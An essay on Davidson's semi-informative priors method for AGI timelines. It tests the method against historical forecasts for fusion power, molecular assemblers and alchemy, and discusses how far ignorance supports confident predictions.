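Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) uses diagrams to explain the model as a sequence of trials that each have the same unknown chance of success. A reader's comment on *Grokking* called the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning and so can't have a sensible probability. Davidson answers this by choosing f from the chance of success over a longer period. If an outsider thinks a new field has a 10% chance of reaching its goal in 20 years, that estimate determines f, and the forecast hardly changes whether a trial lasts a month or a year. The outsider still has to choose a reference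 class, and Davidson accepts that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic, because research usually goes through stages. Davidson tested models in which several steps must be completed in order. These models gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after about 50 years they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of about two. They agree because the forecaster knows only that the whole task is unfinished, and there may be only one step left.

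These figures are a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how AI works or what it can do. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Forecasters who use evidence about AI progress, such as those on Metaculus, expect AGI much sooner. The gap reflects how much weight they give to recent progress, and that weight may or may not be justified.

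### Whether fusion and nanotechnology would have looked near

If outsiders can't rule out AGI, they may not be able to rule out many other technologies either. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that Davidson's method should work equally well for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or medicine that extends life faster than people age. An outsider using the method would have called fusion power "possibly near" for decades from the 1950s on, and molecular assemblers "possibly near" in the 1990s, though neither has arrived.

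For fusion, count from 1947, when John Cockcroft sought out Peter Thonemann, and take f as 1/100, the optimistic end of Davidson's range. At the start of 1958, after 11 years of failure, the chance of fusion power within ten years would have been

10/(99 + 11 + 10)

or 8.3%. Repeating the calculation every ten years gives a figure that falls slowly, to 5.9% at the start of 2008. Together the six forecasts imply a 65% chance that no fusion plant would supply a grid by the end of 2017, and none did. "Possibly near" meant about 7% each time, so the outcome is no embarrassment to the method.

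On the logarithmic score, a sceptic who said 1% for each of the six fusion forecasts would have lost 0.06 points in total, compared with 0.44 for the modest outsider. An enthusiast who said 90% each time would have lost 13.8. The modest outsider would therefore have done slightly worse than the sceptic but far better than the enthusiast.

If fusion had arrived in one of those decades, the sceptic would have lost 4.6 points on that forecast and the modest outsider about 2.7. Over many ten-year forecasts, always saying 7% scores better than always saying 1% if the technology arrives within the decade in more than about 3% of cases. The dispute between modest outsiders and sceptics is therefore partly about how often technologies arrive, which somebody could measure by listing the goals that funded researchers were pursuing in, say, 1960 and counting how many they reached in each decade. Davidson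 suggests a similar test, using what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century.

The result is similar for molecular assemblers. Counting from Eric Drexler's 1986 book, an outsider in 1995 would have put the chance of an assembler within twenty years at 16% with f at 1/100, and at 6% with f at 1/300. That outsider would have thought Drexler's own date of 2015 possible but unlikely.

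Davidson adds a check against judging every ambitious technology to be close to arriving. He supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expects fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within ten years. The probabilities an outsider gives such technologies have to add up to a believable number of arrivals. An outsider who gave fifty of them a 20% chance each would be expecting ten to arrive in a decade. By that standard, an outsider can give many technologies a small probability, but needs a specific reason to give one a large probability.

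The method can also produce very low probabilities, so an outsider who is modest about fusion can still dismiss alchemy. Davidson notes that turning lead into gold this way would need a much earlier starting date and a higher initial chance of being impossible. Suppose, with invented figures, that alchemists tried for 1,400 years, f is 1/300, and the initial chance of impossibility was 50%. Their long failure raises the chance of impossibility to 85%, and the chance of success in the next twenty years is about 0.2%.

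### How far ignorance supports either side

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an essay about AI forecasting, defines the fallacy as inferring that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. It argues that people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years. Even when nobody has any idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

Suppose an outsider is sure that a breakthrough will come within the next century and considers every year equally likely. The chance that it comes within ten years is then 10%, which is too high for "certainly not" and far too low for "probably". Even this outsider claims some knowledge, because someone with no idea when the breakthrough would come could not be sure that it would come within a century.

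A forecaster who assumes a constant rate can be 90% confident that a breakthrough will come within ten years only if h is at least 0.23, which is about a 21% chance each year. Laplace's rule, which Davidson considers far too optimistic, gives more than a 90% chance of success in the next ten years before any year has passed without one, but only 83% after a single unsuccessful year.

We can combine the separate calculations for a technology that funded teams have pursued for 30 years without a public demonstration. Assuming the disclosure lag is half a year, outsiders know of only 29.5 years of failure, and the breakthrough could come in the next ten years or have already come in the last half year. With f at 1/100, the chance of this is 10.5/139, or 7.6%. Allowing for a 20% chance that decisive facts are missing, and a 25% chance of arrival within ten years if they are, raises the result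 to 11%. If f varies from 1/1,000 to 1/50, and the chance of missing facts from 10% to 30%, the result runs from about 3% to 16%. An outsider could therefore reasonably be 84 to 97% confident in saying "not within ten years".

For an idea that nobody knows how to begin, lower figures are reasonable. With f at 1/3,000, 50 years of failure, and a 5% chance that the outsider is missing facts that would raise the probability to 2%, the chance of arrival within ten years is about 0.4%. The outsider can then say "not within ten years" with more than 99% confidence, as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener could about antigravity.

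An independently checked prototype would raise the 11% to about 86%, if it multiplied the odds by 50 as in the earlier example.

An outsider without such news might start with an 11% probability that the technology will arrive within ten years. To be 99% confident that it won't, they need evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the technology is more than ten years away as if it is closer. To be 99% confident that it will, they need evidence that is about 800 times as likely if the technology is less than ten years away as if it is further off.
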